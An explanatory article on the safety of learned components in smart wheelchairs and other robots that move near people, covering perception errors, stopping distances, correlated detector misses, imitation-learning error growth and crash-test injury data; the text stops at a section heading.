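# Safety of learned decision-making in assisted-mobility and autonomous robots near people

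## What do these machines decide, and which decisions are learned?

Assisted-mobility robots are powered machines that help people get about when they have difficulty walking, steering or seeing. *A Comprehensive Review of Smart Wheelchairs* (Leaman and La, 2017) describes a smart wheelchair as typically either a standard powered wheelchair with a computer and sensors added, or a mobile robot base with a seat on top. A robotic walker is a frame on motorised wheels that its user leans on, and a powered exoskeleton is a motorised brace that helps move the wearer's legs. Guide robots lead blind people, usually by a handle. Pavement delivery robots and the carts that take meals and linen round hospitals are not mobility aids, but they raise many of the same problems because they pass close to people, some of them frail.

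The *rider* is the person the machine carries or physically supports. A *bystander* is a person near the machine who is not using it. All of these machines make decisions that affect riders or bystanders several times a second. A wheelchair's software chooses a path and a speed. A walker's software chooses when to roll and when to brake while someone's weight is on the handles. In an exoskeleton, the hard part is working out whether the wearer means to step, stand or sit, and timing the motors to match. A guide robot has to find a gap wide enough for itself and the person beside it.

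Engineers can write such decisions out as rules or fit them to data. A *learned component* is a part of the robot's software whose behaviour its makers fitted to data; most current ones are neural networks. The label "AI" does not reliably distinguish learned components from written rules, and even the research literature can use such terms loosely. Leaman and La's list of machine-learning methods includes neural networks that detect obstacles or reproduce routes taught in advance, but also rule-based and fuzzy controllers, whose behaviour a person wrote down. To find out what a particular machine has learned, one has to examine it stage by stage.

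### A trip to the coffee machine

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, built a smart wheelchair as part of REXASI-PRO, an EU-funded project on trustworthy robot navigation that ran from 2022 to 2025. *Smart Wheelchair with Semi- and Fully Autonomous Navigation* (Mandel, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes the wheelchair's whole processing chain. The first journey in the paper's user study was from a conference room to a coffee machine.

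The rider first speaks the destination into a headset. Whisper, a neural network, transcribes the speech, and Rasa, a language-understanding package that needs training on the sentences riders will use, turns the text into a command. Both are learned and can get a word wrong, but the rider also has to confirm the target on a small keypad. During the ride, the rider keeps the joystick pushed over as a dead-man switch, and letting go interrupts the navigation.

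The chair's sensors are two laser scanners (lidar, which measures distance with reflected light) at front and rear, a depth camera on each side, and encoders that measure wheel rotation. The software uses these to estimate where the chair is through adaptive Monte Carlo localisation, which keeps a set of guesses about the chair's position on a stored map. When the chair moves, the method shifts every guess by the distance measured by the encoders. It then weights each guess x in proportion to p(z | x, m), the probability of getting the laser scan z if the chair were at x on map m, and draws a new set of guesses that favours those with higher weights. The method is statistical, but people specified its probability model by hand rather than training it on examples.

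Most designs next detect people, and this is the stage where a learned component is most common. A network takes in a camera image and returns boxes labelled "person". The DFKI chair has no such stage. Mandel and colleagues list as a limitation that its software handles people and static obstacles alike, so a man waiting in the corridor and a pillar are both occupied cells on a grid. The wider project did use learned detection, but with cameras mounted on the walls. According to Spindox's *REXASI-PRO* (2025), the project's own magazine, the Italian partner Aitek trained the YOLO object-detection network to find people and wheelchairs, using public images and pictures from the test site. The camera system alerts a central coordinating program when an area fills up, or when somebody runs down a corridor towards a blind spot in the chair's path.

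After detecting people, many robots try to estimate where each person will be over the next few seconds, which is called *trajectory prediction*. Developers either train a network on recordings of pedestrians or use a simple rule, such as assuming that everyone keeps their current speed and direction. The DFKI chair doesn't track people, so it can't predict their movements. It responds to where obstacles are now and updates often.

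Route planning is conventional. The planner searches the map with A*, a decades-old algorithm that repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest f = g + h. Here g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. Cells near obstacles are assigned a higher cost, so the route tends to stay away from walls.

The local planner then turns that route into movement. It is a model predictive path integral (MPPI) controller, which simulates slightly different short trajectories, 375 in the DFKI set-up, reaching up to 1.68 seconds ahead. Scoring functions called critics penalise each trajectory for coming close to obstacles, straying from the route or failing to make progress, and the controller bases its next command on the trajectories with the lowest penalties. The team runs this loop 25 times a second. They tuned the critics extensively, which is also a kind of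 fitting, but an engineer can still tell what each penalty is for.

A driving assistant checks commands for collisions 50 times a second before they reach the motors. It is a *safety layer*, a separate and usually simpler system that can slow, change or stop a command. This one, too, consists of hand-written geometric rules.

On the way to the coffee machine, the rider talked to a learned system while a conventional one drove the wheelchair. The project had planned differently. CORDIS's *Framework for safe, green and reliable robotics*, the EU's public record of the project's aims, describes a planned method for embedding safety requirements in deep neural networks for planning, and Euronews (2024) reported that a deep neural network would help to control the wheelchair's motors. DFKI did train a network to imitate experienced wheelchair users, who drove through partly crowded spaces for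 about 30 hours according to Spindox, or about 35 according to Mandel and colleagues. The network took in the chair's position and speed, a local obstacle map and a nearby target, and produced a list of intermediate positions on the way to that target.

Adding simulated data improved the network's score on its training objective, but the network drove a real chair well enough only for short experiments. DFKI had developed the conventional planner partly in case the network fell short, and that planner did the driving. The team still hopes to replace it with a network, this time trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with many simulated robots), so that the chair behaves more acceptably around people.

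Two other recent prototypes divide the work in much the same way. Arreghini, Giusti and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair*, put a lidar and a stereo camera on the Genny Zero, a commercial wheelchair that balances on two wheels. A body-tracking model estimates the positions of 34 joints on a person in front of the camera, and simple rules based on hand position convert these into gestures such as "follow me". Localisation, route search, path following and speed control are standard code. Pai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodule Navigation Platform for Smart Wheelchairs*, combine a transformer network that recognises relations between objects in a scene with a conventional local planner. The sample is small, but in all three prototypes learned components handle perception or interaction with the user, and hand-written code chooses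 the path.

Mistakes by a learned component can still make the path unsafe. If a planner relies on a neural network to detect people, it will not steer around a person the network misses, even if the planning code has no errors.

### Errors when nothing is broken

A *hazard* is a state of the machine and its surroundings that can lead to injury, such as a wheelchair rolling towards a staircase. *Risk* is the probability of an injury combined with its severity. The same hazard can carry very different risks. A wheelchair moving towards a person poses less risk when it is creeping towards an alert adult who is watching it than when it is approaching someone on crutches from behind at full speed.

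A *missed detection* is a person or obstacle that the perception system fails to report. Many are harmless, because the person is walking away or the system detects them in the next image. The harmful ones lead to a *missed danger*, a moment when the machine should stop or give way but decides to proceed. An *unnecessary stop* is the opposite mistake, in which the machine stops when nobody is within the danger distance, the distance inside which it should stop.

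Missed detections and false reports trade off against each other. A typical detector gives each region of an image a score s and reports a person when s reaches some threshold t. The rate of missed detections is P(s < t | person present), and the rate of false reports is P(s ≥ t | no person present). Lowering t reduces missed detections but increases false reports, and a false report close to the chair often causes an unnecessary stop. In practice no threshold brings both rates to zero, because some people score lower than some objects, such as coat stands. A person half hidden behind a door looks like many other things, and a camera records less of the difference in poor light.

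The overlap remains after training, which adjusts the network until the average error over the recorded examples is small. Errors on some rare kind of scene can still be large, and the examples cannot cover everything the machine will meet.

The REXASI-PRO partners tested whether vision-language models, networks that relate images to text, could label stored pictures of indoor scenes as safe or risky for a wheelchair. Every model mislabelled one scene that the human annotators had marked as safe, in which a pedestrian and a staircase were a short way off but nothing was in the chair's way. Spindox points out that too many such false alarms would make the chair brake unnecessarily. The annotators themselves disagreed about another picture, in which a person in a wheelchair sat near the path ahead. Measuring an error rate requires correct labels, and people do not always agree on these when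 a scene is close to the border between safe and unsafe.

A hardware fault is a different sort of thing. A part stops working as built, and the usual protection is a second part, since two batteries seldom die at the same moment. The Genny Zero has two batteries, two control boards and motors with double windings. None of this helped with a problem that Arreghini and colleagues met when the chair was following a person. The estimate of that person's position jittered. Each jump moved the navigation goal, and now and then the planner paused to work out a new path, which sent the chair a command to stop and, immediately afterwards, a command to go. On a chair that balances, stop-and-go turns into rocking, and the rocking sometimes disturbed the tracking in its turn. Every part was in working order. A second copy of the tracker, running on the same images, would have produced the same jitter.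 (The chair was empty, and the team had limited its motors to a torque too low to support a seated user.)

A programming mistake is code that departs from what its author intended, and correcting the faulty line removes it. When a trained network misses an object, there is no faulty line to correct. Engineers can collect more examples and retrain the network, which usually lowers the rate of missed detections, but the new network may fail on scenes that the old one handled.

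The boundary is not sharp, because the localisation method on the DFKI chair can also return a wrong position when nothing is broken. But its assumptions are written down, so an engineer can check which of them failed in a given corridor. With a network, engineers can often only measure its error rate, and that measurement holds only for the *operating conditions* it came from, meaning the places, light, weather, speeds and people for which the makers designed and tested the machine.

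### Slow machines, close to people

Narin, Brian and Smart (2018), in *A Critical Look at Smart Wheelchairs*, argue from their own research experience that a smart wheelchair poses problems that a slow self-driving car would not, starting with the vehicle's shape. A car's software can rely on a fixed outline, but a wheelchair's outline changes when the rider leans out, tilts the seat or hangs a bag on the side. Backpacks and respirators can block the sensors, and the rider's feet hide the floor just ahead, one of the most critical regions for navigation. Planning with a wider margin would handle the changing outline in a spacious public building, but many full-time wheelchair users live in homes with narrow halls and doors, where the same margin can leave the planner unable to find a path.

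Corridors don't have the lanes and right-of-way rules that roads have, and how near a wheelchair may come to someone depends on the setting and the culture. Conventional factory robots don't face this problem because they work behind fences or among trained staff, but a wheelchair has to approach people in queues, in lifts and at tables.

Low speed helps keep people safe. The Genny Zero can reach 20 km/h, but Arreghini and colleagues capped it at 1 metre per second in their experiments, which is slower than most people walk. However, their chair followed its leader at a distance of only 1.25 metres. Narin and colleagues judge that a wheelchair's navigation mistakes are less likely to kill than a car's but far easier to make. The makers of the LUCI driver-assistance system told Digital Trends that "the person is the bumper in a wheelchair", since the rider has no bodywork in front.

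Laboratory robots and self-driving wheelchairs differ most in what happens after a mistake. A laboratory robot has an emergency stop button and someone standing by to press it. Narin and colleagues note that many wheelchair users with severe physical disabilities cannot reliably operate such a button. Some riders also cannot brace for an impact or get out of the chair. The DFKI dead-man switch requires the rider to hold a joystick over and release it at the right moment, which excludes some of the people who would gain most from a self-driving chair.

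### Products and prototypes in late 2026

Private owners can buy this technology in the form of driver assistance. LUCI, which went on sale in 2020, mounts between the power base and the seat of an existing wheelchair (Mobility Management, *LUCI power chair system launches*, 2020). It adjusts the user's steering to avoid collisions and guards against drop-offs that could tip the chair, including some under three inches. Rehab Management lists its sensors as stereo vision, infrared, ultrasonic and radar, but these do not in themselves imply that its decisions are learned. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving*, by Loke, Goh and colleagues, describes a further assistance algorithm they built on top of LUCI. Their algorithm is deterministic by design, so the same inputs always give the same intervention.

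Fully self-driving chairs carry passengers mainly in airports. The rider picks a destination on a touchscreen, and the chair drives there and later returns to its base by itself, according to the Heathrow trial announcement from WHILL (2026), a Japanese-founded manufacturer. By September, WHILL (2026) claimed more than a million rides since 2020 and over 200 devices at 28 locations. It said staff supervise the chairs remotely and can override them. WHILL mentions obstacle detection and automatic braking in its announcements but doesn't specify which functions use learned models. Changi Airport in Singapore launched autonomous wheelchairs with the ground handler SATS in August (Falconer, 2026, *Changi Airport deploys autonomous wheelchairs to enhance accessibility and passenger experience*), and Zurich was trialling four by November (Falconer, 2026, *Zurich Airport to trial self-driving wheelchairs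 to support passengers with reduced mobility*).

Narin and colleagues pointed out that the self-driving chairs of 2018 were meant for people who do not normally use a powered wheelchair, which greatly simplifies the problem. The same is true of these services, since a traveller who finds the walk to the gate too long can usually stand up and get off. For people who normally use a powered wheelchair, self-driving remains largely a research subject. The physical therapist Heather Feldner told UW CREATE, an accessible-technology centre at the University of Washington, that it was only a matter of time before such chairs were ready to be sold to disabled people. Much of the laboratory work aims to share the driving between the user and the chair. In *CoNav Chair* (2025), for example, Yifan Xu and colleagues combine the user's input with autonomous navigation.

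## How does a statistical error become a collision or a fall?

A robot chooses its path using an internal model of the walls, obstacles and people that its sensors have detected. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) points out that the decision-making software has to treat this model as true because it has nothing else to check it against. The paper is about road vehicles, but the same applies to a wheelchair or hospital cart whose planner gets people's positions from a neural network.

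*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) expresses a vehicle's response as R = DP(W + E). W is the true set of objects, E is the perception error, and W + E is the world as the vehicle perceives it. DP is the driving policy, the software that turns perceived objects into commands. E can be a missing object, an object that isn't there, a wrong label or a wrong position.

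The usual scores for object detectors measure only E. A detector might get credit for finding a pedestrian if the box it draws overlaps the true box by at least half, and the score is an average over many images. But injuries come from R, and a large E can leave R unchanged. If a car brakes for a cyclist that its software has labelled a pedestrian, the wrong label may not matter. An error that barely changes the average score can still matter a great deal if it involves a person in the vehicle's path.

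Suppose a wheelchair's detector misses someone standing still ahead, and the chair keeps moving. This missed danger doesn't always lead to a collision, because the person may step aside or the detector may find them while the chair still has room to stop.

### How much room does a wheelchair need?

Between the moment when a person becomes visible to the sensors and the moment when the brakes take hold, the chair keeps its speed v. If this delay lasts t seconds, the chair covers v·t. It then slows at a constant rate a, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so braking adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is

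v·t + v²/(2a).

A wheelchair moving at 6 km/h (1.67 m/s) travels 0.83 metres during a 0.5-second delay and another 1.39 metres while braking gently at 1 m/s², so it needs about 2.2 metres to stop. If a person steps out of a doorway 2 metres ahead and stands still, the chair can't stop in time, however good its detector is. At 3 km/h, with the same delay and braking, it would stop in under 0.8 metres.

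People in corridors are often walking towards the chair. The chair takes 2.17 seconds to stop, during which someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers another 3 metres. The gap needed is therefore about 5.3 metres, which leaves no *clearance* (the free distance between the machine's outline and a person or obstacle) when the chair stops. If the detector also misses the person for the first half-second, the chair and the person get another 1.5 metres closer before the chair begins to react, and the gap needed rises to 6.8 metres.

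A brief missed detection can also greatly increase the speed of contact. If the chair has just enough room to stop before reaching the person standing still, but the detector finds them half a second late, only 0.56 metres remain for braking. The chair then reaches them at 1.3 m/s, more than three-quarters of its original speed.

Harder braking shortens the stopping distance but can throw the rider forward. On level ground, a chair and rider that move as one rigid body start to tip over the front wheels when the deceleration exceeds g·d/h, where g is gravitational acceleration, h is the height of their combined centre of mass, and d is its horizontal distance behind the point where the front wheels touch the floor. With d = 0.3 metres and h = 0.75 metres, the limit is about 3.9 m/s². The limit is lower downhill, and a rider with no belt and little trunk control may pitch out of the seat well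 before the chair tips.

Some falls don't involve a bystander. A chair needs the same 2.2 metres to stop before a staircase, so it can fall if its sensors don't detect the edge from at least that far away. A robotic walker can cause a fall by failing to brake, so that the frame rolls away from the person leaning on it, or by braking unnecessarily, so that the frame stops while the person's body keeps moving.

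### Ten chances to see the same person

A robot's camera captures many images a second, so a detector has several chances to find a person before a collision. How much those chances help depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a visible person in 10% of them. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing the same person for a full second is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that a miss in one frame means a miss in all ten, the probability is one in ten.

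Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes. If a miss is followed by another with probability q, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1·q⁹, which is about one in 5,000 for q = 0.5 and about one in 26 for q = 0.9.

The value of q is likely to be high. Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that a learned detector's errors are likely to be consistent functions of the sensor and the environment, because the detector tends to make the same mistake on very similar inputs. For example, someone half hidden behind a door is still half hidden a tenth of a second later, so a detector that missed them once is likely to miss them again.

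Many robots pass detections to a tracker, which links them over time and estimates whether each object is still there. Standard trackers assume independent errors. Motro and Ghosh give the example of a car that a lidar detector lost for three frames, probably because it was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. Suppose that the tracker had given the car a 0.999 probability of existing, and that it assumes an independent 5% chance of a miss in each frame. After three misses, the probability falls to

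0.05³ × 0.999 / (0.05³ × 0.999 + 0.001) ≈ 0.11.

The car was still there. Motro and Ghosh changed the tracker to allow for objects that are present but temporarily undetectable. With their example settings, the probability that an object was present after three missed detections was 0.875. The change improved tracking with all three detectors tested.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts the frames to a crash in one scenario, where a car approaches a stopped car. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a collision. Assessing this risk therefore requires the probability of 14 misses in a row, which a per-frame error rate does not provide. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, adds a formula that uses single-frame error probabilities to bound the probability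 of a dangerous sequence. The formula can differ between conditions because conditions can change how errors cluster.

Piazzoni and colleagues tested the effect of clustered errors in simulation. They connected Apollo, an open-source driving system, to a driving simulator and replaced its perception with a model whose errors they could control. In one set of tests, the automated car followed another vehicle to a red light while the model switched at random between detecting and not detecting that vehicle. They varied the share of time in which the vehicle was detectable and the average length of the gaps in detection, up to 10 seconds, and ran each experiment at least 30 times.

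Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75%, but higher rates brought no further improvement. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much stronger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short. The 75% figure is specific to that simulated car and should not be applied to a wheelchair, but long gaps are a danger for a wheelchair too, because it also keeps moving during them.

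In another of their tests, a pedestrian crossed the road. The model detected the pedestrian in every frame, so it would have scored perfectly on single-frame detection. But it sometimes lost the link between frames, and the software then treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the probability of losing the link approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it failed to predict that the pedestrian would cross the vehicle's path and didn't brake. Piazzoni and colleagues liken this to the failures behind a fatal collision between an experimental self-driving car and a pedestrian in March 2018.

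In a third scenario, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and the car behaved unsafely even when the model supplied exact positions. The weakness was in the planner, so a better detector would not have helped.

### The price of stopping too often

The easiest way to miss fewer dangers is to stop more readily. Suppose a wheelchair's stopping system makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of them. It will raise 36 false alarms an hour. If the wheelchair also meets two real dangers in that hour and stops for both, about 95% of its stops are unnecessary.

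A designer could require two alarms in a row before the chair stops. This would add a tenth of a second of delay and, if false alarms were independent, cut false stops to about one every 28 hours. But false alarms cluster too. Motro and Ghosh expect most false alarms on the road to come from stationary features seen from a particular angle, and a coat stand that resembles a person in one frame will probably resemble one in the next.

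Unnecessary stops can also be dangerous. Molloy and McDermid give the example of a car that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle and is hit from behind. A jolt can unbalance a rider, and a rider whose chair halts every couple of minutes has good reason to switch the assistance off. Bystanders may also find stops hard to interpret. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), which tested several navigation methods with pedestrians, some participants interpreted a stop as hesitation and reported more discomfort.

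*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, a preprint by Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), measures both missed danger and unnecessary stops. In their earlier laboratory study with one participant, a single-camera system missed no dangers but stopped unnecessarily in 65% of frames. They couldn't tell whether the camera or the stopping rule was responsible, so in the preprint they set out to separate the two.

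They compared two rules that stop the robot when a distance falls below a threshold τ. Let p be a person's position on the ground, r the centre of a disc-shaped robot and R the robot's radius. The planar rule uses the real clearance, d = ‖p − r‖ − R. The lateral rule ignores how far ahead the person is and uses only the sideways distance, d_lat = |(p − r)·e| − R, where e is a unit vector pointing sideways in the camera's view. The lateral rule has some appeal for a robot with one camera, which can usually measure a person's sideways position more accurately than their depth.

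Given exact positions, the lateral rule always stops the robot when the real clearance d is below τ. The sideways part of a displacement is never longer than the whole displacement, so |(p − r)·e| ≤ ‖p − r‖ and therefore d_lat ≤ d. If d is below τ, the lateral distance d_lat is too, and the robot stops.

The same inequality explains the unnecessary stops. For example, if a robot has a radius of 0.3 metres and a threshold of 0.5 metres, and a person is 6 metres ahead and 0.4 metres to one side, the real clearance is 5.7 metres. The lateral rule still stops the robot, because the lateral distance is only 0.1 metres. The robot stops for anyone in a long strip, although only people in a small disc around it are within the danger distance. If people were spread evenly over a strip of length D, the share of justified stops would be the disc's area divided by the strip's, π(τ + R)/(2D), or about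 13% for a strip 10 metres long.

Taiwo and Ekechi checked this on three public recordings of pedestrians (ETH, Hotel and Zara01) with hand-marked ground positions for 898 pedestrians. They placed simulated stationary robots on a one-metre grid over the walking area. The lateral rule used the marked positions as input, so camera error did not contribute to the results. It missed none of 73,026 unsafe events across all scenes and thresholds. However, only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stop decisions were justified, and the simulated robots spent 22% to 52% of the time stopped with nobody inside the threshold.

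They then replaced the marked positions with estimates from the video, using a neural network, YOLOv8m-Pose, to detect people and their joints. The network found only 43% of the marked pedestrians in Zara01 and 26% in Hotel. In a trial on six frames from ETH, it found 9%, and they left that scene out. The most accurate of three methods for placing the detected people on the ground had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.59 metres in Zara01 and 0.51 metres in Hotel, both larger than the 0.5-metre threshold. A Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with a prediction from the person's previous motion, smoothed the positions and continued a track through up to two missed detections.

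With these estimates, the planar rule failed to stop in 56.7% of the unsafe samples in Zara01 and 77.5% of those in Hotel. A sample is one pedestrian, one robot position and one frame. The lateral rule missed fewer, but it now missed some because its guarantee holds only for exact input.

A safety margin was also tried. The robot stops if d̂ − 2σ̂ < τ, where d̂ is the estimated clearance, σ̂ is the filter's estimate of the standard deviation of its position error, and τ is the stopping threshold. A larger σ̂ therefore makes the robot stop earlier.

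| Scene | Stop rule (threshold 0.5 m) | Unsafe samples missed | Stop decisions that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zara01 | Planar | 56.7% | 64.5% |
| Zara01 | Lateral | 38.8% | 17.4% |
| Zara01 | Planar with two-sigma margin | 37.9% | 27.3% |
| Hotel | Planar | 77.5% | 63.8% |
| Hotel | Lateral | 70.6% | 16.8% |
| Hotel | Planar with two-sigma margin | 65.2% | 19.6% |

In all eight combinations of two scenes and four thresholds, the margin missed no more danger than the lateral rule, and in seven it caused fewer unnecessary stops. This result depended on an accurate position estimate. With the least accurate method, which was off by 1.72 metres in Zara01 and 1.39 metres in Hotel, the margin still reduced missed danger but caused unnecessary stops at 2.4 to 3.3 times the lateral rule's rate.

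Taiwo and Ekechi separated the effect of the rule from that of the camera using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They measured the effect of changing the rule with exact positions and with camera estimates, then averaged the two. In Zara01, switching from the planar to the lateral rule changed the rate of missed danger by 0 points with exact positions and by 38.8 − 56.7 = −17.9 points with camera estimates, so the rule's share is about −9 points. The same calculation for perception gives about +48 points. The lateral rule therefore masked some of the perception system's misses by stopping more often.

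Perception's share of the unnecessary stops was slightly negative, about −1 point in Zara01, because the detector missed some distant pedestrians for whom the robot would otherwise have stopped unnecessarily.

Most of the danger that the planar rule missed came from people for whom the system had no position. They account for 33.0 of the 56.7 points in Zara01 and 64.2 of the 77.5 in Hotel, and wrong positions account for the rest. Adding a margin around estimated positions does not help with people whose positions were never estimated. Even with the two-sigma margin, the system did not stop once during 508 of the 1,778 unsafe events in Zara01.

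Errors in position also made predictions less accurate. Two seconds ahead, the filter's forecasts were off by 1.46 metres in Zara01 and 2.06 metres in Hotel. Forecasts that assumed constant speed and direction but started from the marked positions were off by 0.39 and 0.50 metres. The wheelchair in the earlier calculation needs roughly two seconds to stop from 6 km/h, so its planner would have to rely on forecasts about that far ahead.

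The miss rates probably do not apply to a wheelchair. The cameras were mounted high above outdoor walkways, and Taiwo and Ekechi used a general-purpose detector that they had not retrained for such views. The robots were simulated and never moved, so the study did not test braking or how people react to a robot. The researchers also used the hand-made markings to match detections to pedestrians, which ruled out tracking errors in which one person is mistaken for another. The proof about the lateral rule does not depend on these conditions, and other developers can use the same method to separate rule errors from perception errors in their own recordings.

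### When the machine learns to drive by imitation

In all these examples, the error begins in perception and hand-written code chooses the path. A network that has learned to drive can also make errors because of its own earlier actions. In imitation learning, developers record an expert, such as an experienced wheelchair user, and train a network to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. The network learns a *policy*, a rule for turning observations into actions. The simplest form of the method, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as an ordinary set of examples. DFKI trained its imitation network on such recordings.

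*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how small errors build up in such a policy. An expert keeps to the middle of a corridor, so the recordings contain few views from close to the wall. If the network steers slightly wrong, the chair drifts toward the wall, where there are fewer training examples and the network is more likely to steer wrong again. The policy's own driving causes this *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use.

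*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the damage from an imitating policy's mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the probability of a wrong action in situations that the expert visits, and let T be the number of decisions. At worst, a mistake at step t spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing ε(T − t + 1) over all steps gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is within the paper's bound of T²ε. If each mistake affected only its own step, the total would be Tε.

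A small example makes the difference clear. Let ε be 0.001 and let the policy make ten decisions a second. Over ten seconds (T = 100), mistakes that stay isolated would produce 0.1 wrong actions on average, while the bound allows up to 10. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem for which there is an exact formula:

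T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

In that problem each answer depends on the one before, so after a mistake the answers stay wrong until another mistake cancels it. For a network that is 99.9% accurate at every step when given the correct previous answer, the formula gives 4.7 wrong answers over 100 steps and 17.7 over 200. Doubling the length of the task therefore nearly quadruples the errors. A test on recorded drives measures this kind of per-step accuracy, because the recording supplies the expert's position at every step, whatever the network would have done.

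Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers first train a policy on the expert's recordings. They then let the policy drive, record the situations it gets into, ask the expert for the right action in each, add these answers to the data and retrain on all of it. After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost then grows in proportion to u·T·ε, where ε is now the error in situations that the policies visit and u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

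The size of u depends on whether recovery is possible. A chair that has drifted towards a wall can steer back within about a second, so u is small. If it has driven off a kerb, the expert cannot undo the fall. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that u can be as large as T in the worst case, which brings back the quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that there are problems on which DAgger, or any other method that queries the expert during training, cannot do better than behaviour cloning. DAgger is also hard to use on machines that work near people, because somebody has to let a half-trained policy drive to collect its mistakes. The developers can do this in simulation or an empty building, or let the expert keep control part of the time, but the recordings may then lack the crowded scenes that matter most.

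Foster and colleagues (2024) showed that when actions come from a discrete set, such as the words in a sentence, a suitable training objective can remove the harmful effect of task length in some settings. However, a wheelchair's speed and steering vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some tasks with continuous actions, the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the machine is stable (the effect of a small push dies away by itself).

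The proof uses two machines that behave differently, but the learner cannot tell from the expert's recordings which one it is controlling. Doing nothing would keep either machine stable but would not imitate the expert. A policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of the two. As an illustration of exponential growth, a deviation of 1 centimetre that grows by 10% at each decision reaches about 1.2 metres after 50 decisions, or five seconds at ten decisions a second.

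This worst-case result applies to policies that are smooth and choose their action from the current state alone, with at most a fixed amount of added randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that plain behaviour cloning can keep the error small if the expert's recordings are varied enough to cover the surroundings of the usual path. In a wheelchair project, that would be a reason to record drives that begin off-centre or at an odd angle. For machines that may be unstable, they prove that in the worst case no method can avoid exponential error growth by learning from the expert's recordings alone. A chair that balances on two wheels would be such a machine if a learned policy did the balancing.

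*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, more varied data and *action chunking*, in which a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before using a new observation. Nearly all large robot policies now use action chunking. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested the usual explanations on simulated and real robot arms. They found that chunking reduces compounding error, but in many of their tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old did just as well. In a set of 90 simulated tasks, the human demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from camera images recorded ten steps earlier, perhaps partly because people take time to react.

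Near people, acting on old observations adds to the delay t in the stopping distance, though it may be fine for an arm picking up a cup. If a wheelchair's policy made ten decisions a second using observations ten steps old, it would respond to a person in a doorway one second late. At 6 km/h, that adds 1.7 metres to the stopping distance, or 3.1 metres to the gap needed if the person is walking towards the chair.

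## How badly can people be hurt at walking speed?

A wheelchair that brakes too late usually hits somebody at walking speed or less. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) measured the effects of such collisions in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* by driving a robot into crash-test dummies at a vehicle test centre in Biel, Switzerland. The robot, Qolo, is a powered device that carries its rider standing up. It weighed 60 kg empty, when it represented a delivery or cleaning robot, and 133 kg with an adult dummy on board.

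The robot struck either a child dummy (15 kg and about a metre tall, like a child of three to five) or an adult dummy (81.5 kg and 1.8 metres, like an average American man). A rail system brought the robot to 1.0, 1.5 or about 3.1 m/s, and a flat nylon plate on its front hit the child dummy's head, chest or legs, or the adult dummy's lower leg. The top speed corresponds to a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s into a robot coming the other way at 1.5 m/s.

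Sensors in the dummies recorded accelerations, forces and how far the chest was pushed in. Paez-Granados and Billard converted these readings into probabilities of injury using curves from car-safety research. For the head they used the head injury criterion,

HIC = max(Δt · ā^2.5),

where ā is the head's average acceleration, in multiples of gravity, over a time window Δt of at most 15 milliseconds. In the table, "serious" means level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which car-safety engineers use, and "moderate" means level 2 or higher, which includes a broken shin bone (tibia).

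| Part struck, robot's mass, injury | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's head, 133 kg, serious | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Child's chest, 60 kg, serious | 0.4% | 1.1% | 32.4% |
| Child's chest, 133 kg, serious | 0.5% | 1.6% | 50.8% |
| Adult's lower leg, 133 kg, moderate | 7.7% | 14.9% | 33.2% |

At 3.1 m/s, the child also had about a 20% risk of serious neck injury. Children fare worse largely because they are shorter, so a bumper that hits an adult's shin can hit a small child's chest or head.

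The 50.8% figure depends heavily on the choice of risk curve. Paez-Granados and Billard calculated it from how far the robot pushed in the child's chest, 27.6 millimetres, using a curve based on airbag impacts. They also cite reference values from seat-belt tests, which put the risk at 20% for 33 millimetres, so the same impact would carry a risk below 20% on that scale. Most conditions were tested only once, but the adult leg test at 3.1 m/s was run three times and gave 33.0%, 33.2% and 22.1%.

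### Speed, mass and padding

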